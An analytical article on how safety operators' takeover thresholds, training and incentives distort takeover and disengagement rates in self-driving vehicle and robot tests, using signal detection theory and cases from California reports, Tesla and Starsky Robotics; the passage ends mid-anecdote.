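# How differences between safety operators distort takeover rates in vehicle and robot tests

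## Safety operators, takeovers and the rates built on them

A safety operator is a person who supervises a self-driving vehicle or a robot during testing and can take control of it or stop it. In a car, this person is usually called a safety driver or test driver. A takeover is any moment when the operator takes control from the machine or stops it. Developers divide the number of takeovers by the distance, time or number of trials to get the takeover rate, which they treat as a sign of how well the machine copes on its own. But the rate can fall either because the machine has improved or because its operators have become slower to act, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

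### Who supervises, and with what controls

In a test car, the operator sits in the driver's seat and has the ordinary steering wheel and pedals. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, divides the job into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs, in its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). For early testing, the group recommends adding a co-driver to help monitor the system so that the operator can concentrate on safety. Either of them may raise a concern, so some takeovers presumably begin when the co-driver speaks up.

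Trucks are mostly tested the same way. California's 2026 rules require makers of heavy autonomous trucks to begin testing with a safety driver, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Takeovers also depend on where that person sits. In May 2025, less than three weeks after starting driverless commercial service in Texas, the trucking company Aurora moved an observer from the rear of the cab into the driver's seat of its trucks there. The truck's manufacturer had asked for the change, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025). Aurora's system still did the driving, but someone in the cab could now intervene, so there could be takeovers to count.

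Small shuttles and pods may have no steering wheel or driver's seat at all. For these the UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) has the category of a safety operator who need not sit in the vehicle but must be able to override it at any time. Away from public roads, and with a vehicle that cannot exceed 15 miles per hour, the minimum is an emergency stop control. (That is the wording of November 2023. The update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) lists a revision in June 2026 that simplified the safety driver requirements.)

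The *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, distinguishes two kinds of remote supervision. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A remote assistant does not drive the vehicle but gives it information or a new goal, and can alert it that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. Here, a remote assistant counts as a safety operator only if they can stop the vehicle during a test, not just offer advice.

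In early trials, delivery robots on pavements often have an attendant walking nearby, or someone in an office who watches video and can halt or steer the robot. In laboratory tests of robot arms, the supervisor is commonly the researcher running the experiment, who keeps a stop button within reach. A supervisor with only a stop button cannot make small corrections, so a problem that a safety operator in a car would handle with a touch of the brake ends the whole trial.

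### Takeovers and hand-backs

The machine can also hand control to the operator. Self-driving software constantly tests itself, and when a test fails badly enough, the system tells the operator to take the wheel. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, reproduces a Volkswagen log entry from November 2014, found in California's public files, that contains little more than a time, a takeover request and the words "watchdog error". A watchdog is a timer that trips when a program stops responding, so this takeover request involved no human judgement about the traffic.

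Human judgement enters earlier, when engineers decide which faults are serious enough for the software to hand back control. Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, points out that most internal warnings are harmless and that each team sets its own threshold. But that threshold is written into the code, so it is the same for every car running the same version and is not affected by fatigue. A change in the rate of hand-backs therefore comes mainly from software, hardware and roads, while a change in the rate of takeovers started by operators may come from the operators themselves. Anyone comparing two rates should first count hand-backs and operator-initiated takeovers separately.

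California's regulation defined a "disengagement" as switching off autonomous mode either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. People in the industry also use the word when a driver switches the system off for a rest break or at the end of a planned test, which is why the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids it. California dropped disengagement reporting in the rules it approved in April 2026 because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports included precautionary and routine interventions.

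Most of the disengagements in those reports began with a driver's decision. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study by Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) for the US Department of Transportation, counted 8,216 disengagements for 2022 and 6,562 for 2023. Drivers started about 89 percent of them in the first year and 84 percent in the second. Apple filed 73 percent of the 2022 reports and 49 percent of the 2023 reports, so these shares reflect Apple's practice more than any other company's.

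### Warranted and precautionary takeovers

A takeover is warranted if, without it, the machine would have caused harm or broken a stated safety rule. Nissan logged a likely case in May 2016, when one of its test cars did not detect the vehicle ahead and the driver took control. A takeover is precautionary if the machine would have handled the situation safely. Suppose a pedestrian looking at a phone drifts towards the kerb, and the operator brakes. If the car had already detected her and would have slowed in time, the takeover was precautionary. It was still sensible, because the operator could not tell what the car was about to do.

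A takeover can be needed or needless whether the driver or the software starts it. Banerjee and colleagues, however, describe disengagements started by the driver as cautionary and automated ones as signs of a design limitation. Their own sample contains the Nissan entry, in which a driver intervened because the car had missed something it needed to see. Hand-backs by the software are also often needless. By Templeton's account, later testing may show that the software could have carried on. The log usually records who acted, but judging whether the action was needed takes more work because it requires estimating what would have happened without it.

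The usual method is to rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the software continue without the human. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, listed what such a replay can turn up in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). At one end the operator worried about nothing, and at the other the car would have hit something, with anything from a harmless touch to a death as the result. In between lie awkward cases:

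- another driver created the tricky situation;
- the car would have done something undesirable but not dangerous;
- the car would have done something dangerous with nobody there to be hurt, such as weaving out of its lane on an empty road.

The definition includes the words "stated safety rule" because of the empty-road case. The takeover was warranted if the company's rules forbid leaving the lane, but precautionary if they cover only collisions. Two companies could replay the same footage and classify the takeover differently, so companies have to write down their rules before they start counting.

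RAND, an American research institute, cautioned in 2018 that replaying a takeover in simulation replaces the variability of human drivers with that of simulators, which may predict badly what would have happened without the takeover. One difficulty is predicting what other people on the road would have done. Banerjee and colleagues describe a crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Waymo prototype had decided to yield to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The test driver took over as a precaution and had little choice but to brake, and a car changing lanes behind hit the back of the prototype. Judging whether that takeover was warranted or precautionary would require knowing whether the prototype was about to stop by itself, and what the driver behind would have done if it had.

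### From a count to a rate

The takeover rate is the number of takeovers divided by exposure, the amount of testing in which a takeover could have occurred. For road vehicles, exposure is usually the number of miles driven in autonomous mode. Hours are more suitable for machines that move slowly or stand still for long periods, and trials for a robot arm that repeats a task. Journalists and companies often prefer the inverse, miles per takeover, where a higher number looks better.

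The figures that Banerjee and colleagues compiled from two years of California reports serve as an example. They count disengagements, so hand-backs are included.

| Company and reporting period | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2015–2016 | 1,485 | 106 | 71.4 | 14 |
| Nissan, 2016–2017 | 4,099 | 29 | 7.1 | 141 |
| Waymo, 2015–2016 | 424,332 | 341 | 0.80 | 1,244 |
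| Waymo, 2016–2017 | 635,868 | 123 | 0.19 | 5,170 |

In the earlier period, Mercedes-Benz reported one disengagement every 1.7 miles. Waymo's figure of 1,244 miles is more than 700 times as high. Differences in the cars, roads, drivers and counting rules may all have contributed. The counting rules certainly did, because Waymo, according to RAND, used simulations of the kind just described in preparing its reports, so its count is not simply the number of takeovers.

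Measuring exposure in hours or in miles can change how two vehicles compare. If a shuttle averages 6 miles per hour and a motorway truck averages 60, and each has one takeover an hour, their hourly rates are equal but the truck's rate per mile is a tenth of the shuttle's. The method of averaging can also change the result. Banerjee and colleagues give an average of 262 miles per disengagement, aggregated by car and by manufacturer, but dividing their total of 1,116,605 miles by their total of 5,328 disengagements gives 210. Waymo drove about 95 percent of those miles and reported under 9 percent of the disengagements, so neither average is close to Waymo's own figure or a typical competitor's.

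Many people still rely on these numbers. Engineers use takeovers to find faults and to track a system across software versions. RAND found that companies, states and the US federal government used disengagements as a safety measure without a common standard. Investors look to them for signs of progress because the industry publishes few others. The press used the California reports as a yearly ranking of companies. *Beyond disengagements and miles*, Lampinen's article in the trade magazine *Automotive World*, starts with these statistics and then turns to the search for better ones.

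### The threshold behind the count

Safety operators differ in how much apparent danger they will accept before they take over. The level at which an operator takes over is their takeover threshold. Operators with a low threshold take over early and often.

Suppose a test car approaches a parked van 100 times. On 99 approaches, its software would start braking three seconds before impact, which is soon enough to stop. On the other, it fails to detect the van. An operator with a low threshold brakes whenever the car is four seconds from impact and has not slowed. This operator takes over all 100 times, and 99 of those takeovers are precautionary. An operator with a higher threshold waits until two seconds remain and takes over only once, when the software fails. If two seconds are enough to stop, both operators prevent the only crash, but their takeover rates for the same car differ by a factor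 of 100.

Real operators are less mechanical than that, but their influence on takeover rates is well known. RAND said disengagements depend on the driver's training, which may reflect the company's risk aversion, and on the driver's own risk tolerance. Axios' *The new AV challenge* (2018) called them an imperfect measure for much the same reason. Neither source estimated the size of the effect.

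A difference in thresholds is most misleading when it coincides with the comparison being made. It is then a confound, meaning something that changes along with the thing being compared and also affects the measurement, so its effect is mistaken for a real difference. Templeton describes a confound unrelated to operators. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell sharply in the figures he reviewed in 2022, when the company had moved to a new vehicle and had also shifted its testing from Silicon Valley to the harder streets of San Francisco. Waymo blamed the new vehicle, but because both changes came together, nobody could tell from the published rate how much the streets had contributed. Operators can cause the same problem. If a company installs new software in the same week that it tells its drivers to wait longer before taking over, the takeover rate will probably fall, and people will attribute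 the drop to the software.

Training, incentives, trust and fatigue should be checked separately, because each can affect an operator's threshold for taking over or ability to act on it. Operators learn from training and instructions what counts as a reason to act. According to Khan and colleagues, many of the drivers behind the 2022 and 2023 California reports had orders to disengage if they had any doubt. Incentives can have the opposite effect, since an operator who knows that the employer wants a low count has a reason to wait. Trust tends to grow as the machine succeeds, and an operator who has watched it manage the same junction 200 times may let it get closer to danger than a newcomer would. Fatigue slows reactions and weakens attention, so a tired operator may act late or miss the danger altogether, which lowers the count without improving safety.

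Anyone comparing takeover rates from different companies, periods or sites has to decide how much of the difference is due to the machine. Waymo's miles per disengagement, for example, rose from 1,244 to 5,170. The software presumably improved over that year, but the reported fleet also grew from 49 cars to 70, which may well have meant new drivers, and the totals do not show whether the drivers' instructions changed.

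Part of any such gap may come from the operating domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is tested. (The industry's similar term, "operational design domain", refers to the conditions a system is designed for, which can be wider than those of a given test.) The domain can change a lot from year to year. City streets accounted for about 60 percent of California's disengagements in 2022 and 24 percent in 2023, according to Khan and colleagues. Analysts can see that shift because the state's form had a field for the type of road. It also had fields for the date, the vehicle, who or what started the disengagement, and a description of the cause, but none for the operator's training, instructions, pay or hours on shift.

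## How the same vehicle can produce very different takeover rates

Researchers can use signal detection theory to work out how much a safety operator could affect the takeover rate. The theory deals with people who must decide whether something is there when their impression of it is unreliable. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Safety operators do a similar job but have less time to decide.

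### From an impression to a takeover

Every test drive includes situations that worry the operator. Some are hazards, which the machine would mishandle without a takeover, and the rest are harmless because the machine would cope. The operator cannot tell them apart at first, because a car that will brake late looks the same as one that will not brake at all.

The operator has an impression of danger, which the theory treats as a single number. Hazards usually produce higher numbers than harmless situations, but the two ranges overlap. In the standard model, which *Beyond detection rate* explains in a short primer, the observer responds whenever this number exceeds a criterion, c. For a safety operator, c is the takeover threshold.

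There are four possible outcomes. Acting on a hazard is a warranted takeover, and acting on a harmless situation is a precautionary one. Leaving a hazard alone is a missed hazard. Leaving a harmless situation alone is correct, and nobody records it. The takeover rate adds the warranted and precautionary takeovers together:

takeover rate = (hazards per mile × chance of acting on a hazard) + (harmless but worrying situations per mile × chance of acting on one)

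We can calculate how often an operator acts if we assume that both kinds of impression follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless situations and d′ ("d-prime") for hazards. Psychologists use d′, the distance between the two curves, as the measure of sensitivity. An operator who acts when an impression exceeds the threshold c has a Φ(d′ − c) chance of acting on a hazard and a Φ(−c) chance of acting on a harmless situation, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

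### One vehicle, three operators

In this invented example, a vehicle meets 2 hazards and 200 harmless but worrying situations every 1,000 miles, and its operators have a sensitivity of 2. Three operators who differ only in their criterion would produce the following results over that distance.

| Criterion | Warranted takeovers | Precautionary takeovers | All takeovers | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
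| 1 | 1.68 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.55 | 5.6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 1.68 |

The vehicle is the same in every row, yet the highest takeover rate is 57 times the lowest. Miles per takeover range from 30 to about 1,700. The operator with the lowest takeover rate, which looks best, misses five times as many hazards as the operator with the highest.

The takeover rate changes so much because harmless situations outnumber hazards by 100 to 1. At a criterion of 1, the operator acts on 84 percent of the hazards and only 16 percent of the 200 harmless situations, but that is still nearly 32 unnecessary takeovers. Raising the criterion prevents most of them, so the total falls sharply.

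The share of takeovers that were warranted is no better a guide to safety. It rises from 5 percent in the top row to 54 percent in the bottom row, which makes the operator who misses most of the hazards appear to have the best judgement.

Suppose a new software version doubles the hazards to 4 per 1,000 miles, and in the same week the operators' criterion moves from 1 to 2. The takeover rate falls from 33.4 to about 6.6. By that measure the vehicle appears five times better, although missed hazards have risen from 0.32 to 2.

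Few experiments have everyone supervise the same machine, but one robotics study did. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to step in once per tunnel if it needed help. The runs were prerecorded, so everyone saw identical behaviour until they intervened. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own.

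The study measured when people intervened, not how often. On a longer test, people who step in earlier would presumably also step in more often, since some hesitations pass without intervention. Only five participants counted as experienced, and the degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated all 108 responses as independent, although each of the 27 participants gave four. This makes the result look more certain than it is. Its direction is still what the model predicts for operators with different criteria.

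Engineers who simulate human supervisors have to choose a criterion explicitly. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) trains robots from human interventions and uses nearly the same formula. The chance that a person intervenes is Φ(advantage − c), where the advantage is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. For their simulated experiments, the researchers tuned c until interventions made up less than 30 percent of the run, so they could set the intervention rate without changing the robot's abilities.

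### Acting less readily and seeing less clearly

An operator can also miss more hazards without becoming more tolerant of risk. Suppose the criterion stays at 2 but hazards become harder to recognise, so their mean drops from 2 to 1 and sensitivity halves. The operator now acts on 16 percent of hazards, down from 50 percent, and missed hazards rise from 1.0 to 1.68 per 1,000 miles.

The takeover rate falls only slightly, from 5.6 to 4.9, because only one of the original 5.6 takeovers was a response to a hazard and the precautionary ones continue as before. This 12 percent drop could easily be mistaken for a month in which the vehicle did slightly better. An operator with full sensitivity and a criterion of 3 also misses 1.68 hazards, but records 0.59 takeovers. Two operators can therefore miss the same number of hazards while their takeover rates differ by a factor of eight.

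The same loss of sensitivity can leave the takeover rate almost unchanged or multiply it by six, depending on its cause. In the case above, hazards looked less alarming. Glare or heavy rain might instead make every impression noisier. If the means stay at 0 and 2 but the standard deviation doubles, the curves overlap as much as in the earlier case, so sensitivity is again 1. An operator who still acts whenever the impression exceeds 2 catches half the hazards, as before, but now also acts on 16 percent of the harmless situations, which raises the rate to 32.7.

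Psychologists separate the two properties by recording both proportions: how often the person responds when there is something to respond to (the hit rate) and how often when there is not (the false-alarm rate). With z as the inverse of Φ, Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

On the scale used here, the criterion is −z(false-alarm rate). An operator who acts on 50 percent of hazards and 2.3 percent of harmless situations has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 2. Calculating these values requires a set of situations known to be hazardous or harmless, including the ones in which the operator did nothing. A log of takeovers contains no such set, so estimating an operator's criterion requires a separate test.

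### Why one count cannot give both the hazards and the criterion

Suppose a company publishes a rate of 5.55 takeovers per 1,000 miles. Grant the reader more than any real reader would have, namely that there were 200 harmless situations and that the operators' sensitivity was 2. All of these combinations produce exactly the published figure:

| Criterion | Hazards per 1,000 miles | Missed hazards per 1,000 miles |
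|---|---|---|
| 1.915 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 9.7 |
| 3.0 | 33 | 28 |

The top row describes a vehicle that never needed its operator, while the bottom row describes one that would mishandle something every 30 miles, supervised by people who usually don't take over when it does. Both rows are possible because the formula for the takeover rate is one equation with two unknowns, the hazard rate and the criterion, so a change in one can always offset a change in the other. Driving more miles would make the figure of 5.55 more precise but wouldn't help determine which row is correct.

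Epidemiologists use the same equation. When a disease test makes mistakes, the share of animals testing positive is the share that are sick and correctly detected plus the share that are healthy and wrongly flagged. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, note that this equation has three unknowns (how common the disease is, and the test's accuracy on sick and on healthy animals) but only one piece of information to estimate them from. The problem is worse for takeover rates, because a vet at least knows how many animals were tested, while the people running a test fleet know how many miles it drove but not how many worrying situations occurred in those miles.

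Testing cattle for bovine tuberculosis shows why precautionary takeovers are so common. In a herd where about 1 percent of the cattle are infected, a blood test that detects 91 percent of infected animals and clears 96.5 percent of healthy ones is still wrong about four out of five of the animals it flags. Even a good detector mostly raises false alarms when what it detects is rare, so a high proportion of precautionary takeovers doesn't show that an operator is nervous.

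If somebody has measured the operators' hit and false-alarm rates, the equation can run backwards. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe the epidemiologists' version of this correction. For takeovers, with the number of harmless situations known, it becomes

hazards = (takeovers − harmless situations × false-alarm rate) ÷ hit rate

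With 5.55 takeovers, a false-alarm rate of 2.275 percent and a hit rate of 50 percent, this calculation gives the correct 2 hazards. However, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. A rate of 2.0 percent gives 3.1 hazards, 2.5 percent gives 1.1, and 3.0 percent gives −0.9, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues take such results as a sign that the accuracy figures were wrong or do not carry over to the group under study.

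In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) in a health survey in East Africa had a positive rapid HIV test. The correction lowered this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty came from the validation data, which included only 32 people without the infection. Validation data for safety operators would have to come from the same operators working under the same instructions, because a different briefing could change both rates.

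Lewis and Torgerson describe another solution, which is to collect more kinds of information. Three independent tests on one population provide enough separate counts to estimate all the unknowns, as do two tests on two populations with different disease rates. For takeover rates, the equivalent would be to have several operators judge the same scenes. But tests that make the same mistakes are not independent, and several operators are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous scene.

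Sorting takeovers into warranted and precautionary ones is of limited help. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examines police searches, where researchers had tried to detect bias by comparing how often officers search each group and how often those searches succeed. The paper constructs a case in which both measures suggest bias against one group of drivers, although officers search that group at a 30 percent likelihood of guilt and the other group at only 25 percent. This can happen because guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in one group than in the other.

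Two vehicles can also have the same takeover figures when their operators use different criteria. At a criterion of 2, the example vehicle has 1 warranted and 4.55 precautionary takeovers. Suppose a second vehicle meets 3.2 hazards and 733 harmless situations per 1,000 miles, perhaps because it drives on busier streets. If its operators use a criterion of 2.5, its takeover count and warranted share are the same as the first vehicle's, but its operators miss 2.2 hazards, compared with 1 for the first vehicle's operators.

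### The criterion a rational operator would choose

Operators do not pick a criterion at random. It ought to depend on how common hazards are and on what each kind of error costs. Let M be the cost of missing a hazard, over and above the cost of taking over in time, and let P be the cost of a needless takeover, such as a delay or a car braking hard behind. At any given impression, taking over is the better choice if

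hazards × height of the hazard curve × M > harmless situations × height of the harmless curve × P

The operator should therefore act when the ratio of the two heights exceeds (harmless situations ÷ hazards) × (P ÷ M). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) has the same rule for people who check AI-assisted work for errors. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of heights at an impression x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

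ideal c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(harmless situations ÷ hazards) × (P ÷ M)]

(Locke and Robinson's formula has no d′/2 because they measure the criterion from the midpoint between the curves.)

The formula also shows how much worse a missed hazard would have to be than a needless takeover to justify a given criterion. With 100 harmless situations to each hazard and a sensitivity of 2, a criterion of 1 is ideal if a missed hazard is 100 times as bad, and a criterion of 2 is ideal if it is about 14 times as bad. The operator with a criterion of 3, whose rate looked so good, is behaving as if a missed hazard were less than twice as bad as a needless takeover. Many missed hazards end without a collision, which lowers the average harm from a miss, but a ratio that low would be hard to defend on a public road.

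Hazard frequency appears inside the logarithm in the formula for the ideal criterion. If a software update halves the number of hazards and changes nothing else, the ideal criterion rises by ln 2 ÷ d′, or 0.35 when sensitivity (d′) is 2. The takeover rate then falls both because there are fewer hazards and because a rational operator is less willing to intervene.

After the update, there is 1 hazard per 1,000 miles, and the operator who had a criterion of 2 raises it to 2.35. That operator's takeover rate drops by 59 percent, from 5.55 to 2.26, although hazards fall by 50 percent and missed hazards by only 36 percent. If the criterion had stayed at 2, the takeover rate would have fallen by 9 percent. Most of the drop therefore comes from the operator's sensible response to a real but smaller improvement.

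The size of the exaggeration depends on the starting criterion. From a criterion of 1, the same update lowers the takeover rate by 44 percent, slightly less than the fall in hazards but more than twice the 19 percent fall in missed hazards. If the update also halves the number of harmless situations, for example because the car now brakes earlier and more smoothly, the ratio inside the logarithm stays the same. The ideal criterion therefore does not change, and the takeover rate halves along with the hazards.

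People probably shift less than the formula prescribes. Locke and Robinson report that healthy observers commonly shift less than the ideal. In an experiment they re-analysed, participants had to tell two tones apart and earned four times as much for correctly identifying one as for the other. The ideal shift was about 0.4, but the control group's average was 0.13, about a third of that.

An operator who shifted their criterion a third of the way after the update, to about 2.12, would record 3.9 takeovers, 30 percent fewer than before. That understates the halving of hazards, so an analyst who does not know how far the operators have shifted cannot tell whether the change in takeover rate overstates or understates the change in hazards.

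Operators also need to find out that hazards have become rarer. An operator who supervises 100 miles a day would meet one hazard every five days before the update and one every ten days after it. Noticing the difference would take weeks, unless a colleague mentioned it. Studies of rare targets do point towards a shift. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss rare road hazards more often than common ones, and *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* attributes such misses mainly to a stricter criterion.

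### Where the model is too simple

In the model, the operator forms one impression of each situation and makes one decision. In traffic, the impression builds up over seconds and the operator can act at any point. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Most were private drivers rather than safety operators, but they faced a similar choice.

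For 1,887 episodes in which the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead, the researchers calculated "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining gap, and compared it with the looming that typical human braking would have produced. For every 0.01 per second by which the actual looming was higher, the odds that the assistance would disengage within the next quarter of a second rose by about 20 percent. The measure did little to help predict individual takeovers, but the pattern fits drivers becoming more concerned as the car fails to brake.

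A more realistic model would have the operator take over once accumulated evidence reaches a limit. Earlier research cited by Wang and Zhou found that such models describe the start of emergency braking better than a fixed reaction time does. The operator's limit then determines when a takeover happens as well as whether it does. Waiting lowers the count because the machine has time to resolve harmless situations, but it also leaves less time to deal with real hazards. In 78.5 percent of 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing in when the assistance switched off, the time left until impact fell lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. The log may therefore record a takeover even when the operator waited too long to deal with the hazard.

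The exact figures in the example also depend on the assumption of a bell curve, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. At a criterion of 3, an operator acts on about one harmless situation in 740, and a curve with a slightly different tail could multiply that rate while looking the same everywhere else.

Finally, the model wrongly treats situations as independent. In Wang and Zhou's data, takeovers average 45 per driver and six per drive. A blocked junction may trigger several takeovers in ten minutes, and an operator's criterion affects every situation on their shift. A thousand takeovers by ten operators therefore provide much less information than a thousand independent takeovers would.

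A fleet whose operators have different criteria can have a much higher takeover rate than one whose operators all share the average criterion. If operators with a criterion of 1 drive half of a fleet's miles and operators with a criterion of 3 drive the other half, the rate is 17 per 1,000 miles, compared with 5.6 if every operator had a criterion of 2. The mixed fleet's rate is higher because the cautious operators, those with a criterion of 1, account for nearly all the takeovers. If their share of the miles falls to a quarter, the fleet's rate drops to 8.8, even though the vehicles and the way each operator supervises them stay the same.

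## Finding out what operators were trained, told and rewarded to do

A company can change its operators' takeover threshold with a single paragraph in a handbook. To check a difference between two takeover rates, an analyst therefore first obtains each side's written takeover policy, training syllabus and details of its incentives, meaning anything that rewards or penalizes the person who decides whether to take over. The analyst then asks whether each would make operators act sooner, which means a lower threshold, or later.

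Policies are usually the easiest to classify. In December 2018 Apple wrote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles to explain why its test cars had so many disengagements. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*, Apple required drivers to take control "any time the system encounters a scenario beyond our currently proven abilities". Its examples included construction zones, approaching emergency vehicles and unexpected objects near the road. A driver following this policy takes over in a construction zone whether or not the car was about to do anything wrong. The threshold for taking over is very low, so a high takeover rate mostly shows that drivers followed the policy.

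Training is harder to classify, because one syllabus can have opposite effects on how readily trainees take over. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends exercises on a closed course in which actors perform scripted movements and the trainers know how the vehicle will respond. Trainees who see the vehicle handle these scenes will probably wait longer before taking over in similar ones on the road. The next stage is fault injection, in which instructors put the vehicle into situations it cannot handle so that the trainee has to intervene. This probably makes trainees quicker to act, and it may also improve their sensitivity by teaching them what a failure looks like.

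Better sensitivity can raise the takeover rate too. With the invented vehicle from the earlier example, an operator with a criterion of 2 and a sensitivity of 2 acts on 50 percent of hazards. If training makes hazards easier to recognise and raises sensitivity to 3, the operator acts on 84 percent. The takeover rate then rises from 5.55 to 6.2, so the company looks slightly worse because it trained its operators better.

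Incentives change the operator's penalty for each kind of error, so they can change takeover rates even when the written policy stays the same. Suppose a bonus scheme doubles the penalty for a needless takeover and changes nothing else. Under the formula for a rational operator, the ideal criterion rises from 2 to 2.35, which cuts the takeover rate by 53 percent and raises missed hazards from 1.0 to 1.3 per 1,000 miles. Operators who shifted only a third as far, as the control group did in the tone experiment that Locke and Robinson re-analysed, would still record 22 percent fewer takeovers.

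### Questions for a testing company

It makes sense to start with dated documents, because they are hard to change later, and to leave interviews until last, when the answers can be compared with the other evidence.

1. Which takeover policy applied on each day of both test periods? Ask for every version, including emails and briefing notes that changed the policy informally.
2. What did the company count as a takeover, and did the counting rule change?
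3. What did operators practise in training, and what made a trainee fail? If trainees fail for acting late but never for acting needlessly, they learn a low threshold.
4. Who taught new operators on the road, and did the same people teach both groups?
5. What happens to an operator after a takeover that reviewers consider needless, and after one they consider late? Retraining or a reprimand for either will move the threshold away from it.
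6. Who sees the takeover rate, and does anyone's pay, contract or ranking depend on it? Include investors and executives who come for demonstration rides.
7. What did crews hear about each software release before they first drove it?
8. What do the operators themselves think the company wanted? Ask them separately, without a manager present, and compare their answers with the written policy.

If a company doesn't want to hand over internal documents, an outside auditor can read them and confirm that the policy was the same in both periods. As a precedent, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the self-driving developer Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers, according to a December 2021 notice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (2023).

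### Instructions to act early and instructions to wait

In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, published a post about takeovers that were not caused by a failure of the car. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other drivers, and sometimes out of caution when the car could have handled the situation. Vogt compared the cautious takeovers to sitting in the back of someone else's car and feeling the urge to grab the wheel. GM Authority quotes him as writing that on sufficiently complex streets it is "nearly impossible" for even a well-trained and attentive person to avoid touching the wheel.

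Courtesy takeovers fit the threshold model poorly because the operator is not judging danger. If a car hesitates at a junction with a queue behind it, the operator may take over just to let people through. How often that happens depends on the traffic and on what the company has told its operators about blocking the road. Anyone comparing two takeover rates should ask for a separate count of these takeovers.

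Vogt had an interest in this argument, since Cruise tested in San Francisco and he objected to using disengagements to compare companies. The two accounts of his post give no figure for the share of takeovers that were courteous or cautious, but other sources offer some support. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported that Uber's internal figures from Arizona suggested its safety drivers regularly intervened out of caution. In the article about the California reports that Robohub also carried, Templeton noted that safety drivers learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable. Google had told its drivers in 2015 to take over if they had any doubt.

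Some Tesla test drivers describe the opposite instruction, which was to take over only to prevent a crash. In 2024 Business Insider interviewed nine current and former drivers from Tesla's Project Rodeo, along with three engineers. Most asked to remain anonymous. Braga (2024), *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, and Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* summarise the findings. The instruction was part of the training for the project's "critical intervention" team. According to drivers and internal documents, supervisors encouraged drivers to avoid taking over, so cars rolled through red lights and swerved into other lanes with the software still in control.

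One former test driver, John Bernal, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking. Another driver braked when the car was about three feet from a cyclist, and said his trainer called the timing "perfect". Neither article includes a reply from Tesla or gives a takeover rate. None of the drivers interviewed had been in a crash involving the software.

Tesla's engineers had a technical reason for wanting late takeovers. If the driver acts early, nobody finds out what the software would have done. Other companies try to find out by replaying takeovers in a simulator. Electrek notes that Waymo reportedly has a team doing work similar to that of Tesla's drivers, but in closed environments with dummies. When drivers delay takeovers on a public road, serious errors can leave no takeover in the log. If a company's safety rules include traffic law, each red light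 that a driver let the car run was a missed hazard.

Project Rodeo also had more than one threshold for taking over. According to Braga, drivers outside the critical-intervention team also felt pressure to let risky situations continue, but they had a different formal task, and one team drove entirely by hand. A single takeover rate for the whole programme would therefore change whenever one team drove a larger share of the miles, even if the operators and cars stayed the same.

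### When the count becomes a target

Starsky Robotics, an American developer of self-driving trucks, found that its drivers' behaviour could change without any instruction to wait. The company described what happened in an article on the technology website HackerNoon. Early in its development, Starsky had a big status board that tracked several measures of its system and displayed miles per disengagement most prominently. Management made clear that this figure was important to investors, and the figure began to improve.

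After a few weeks of improvement, the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had been letting it carry on as long as it did not threaten other traffic, believing that this helped the company.

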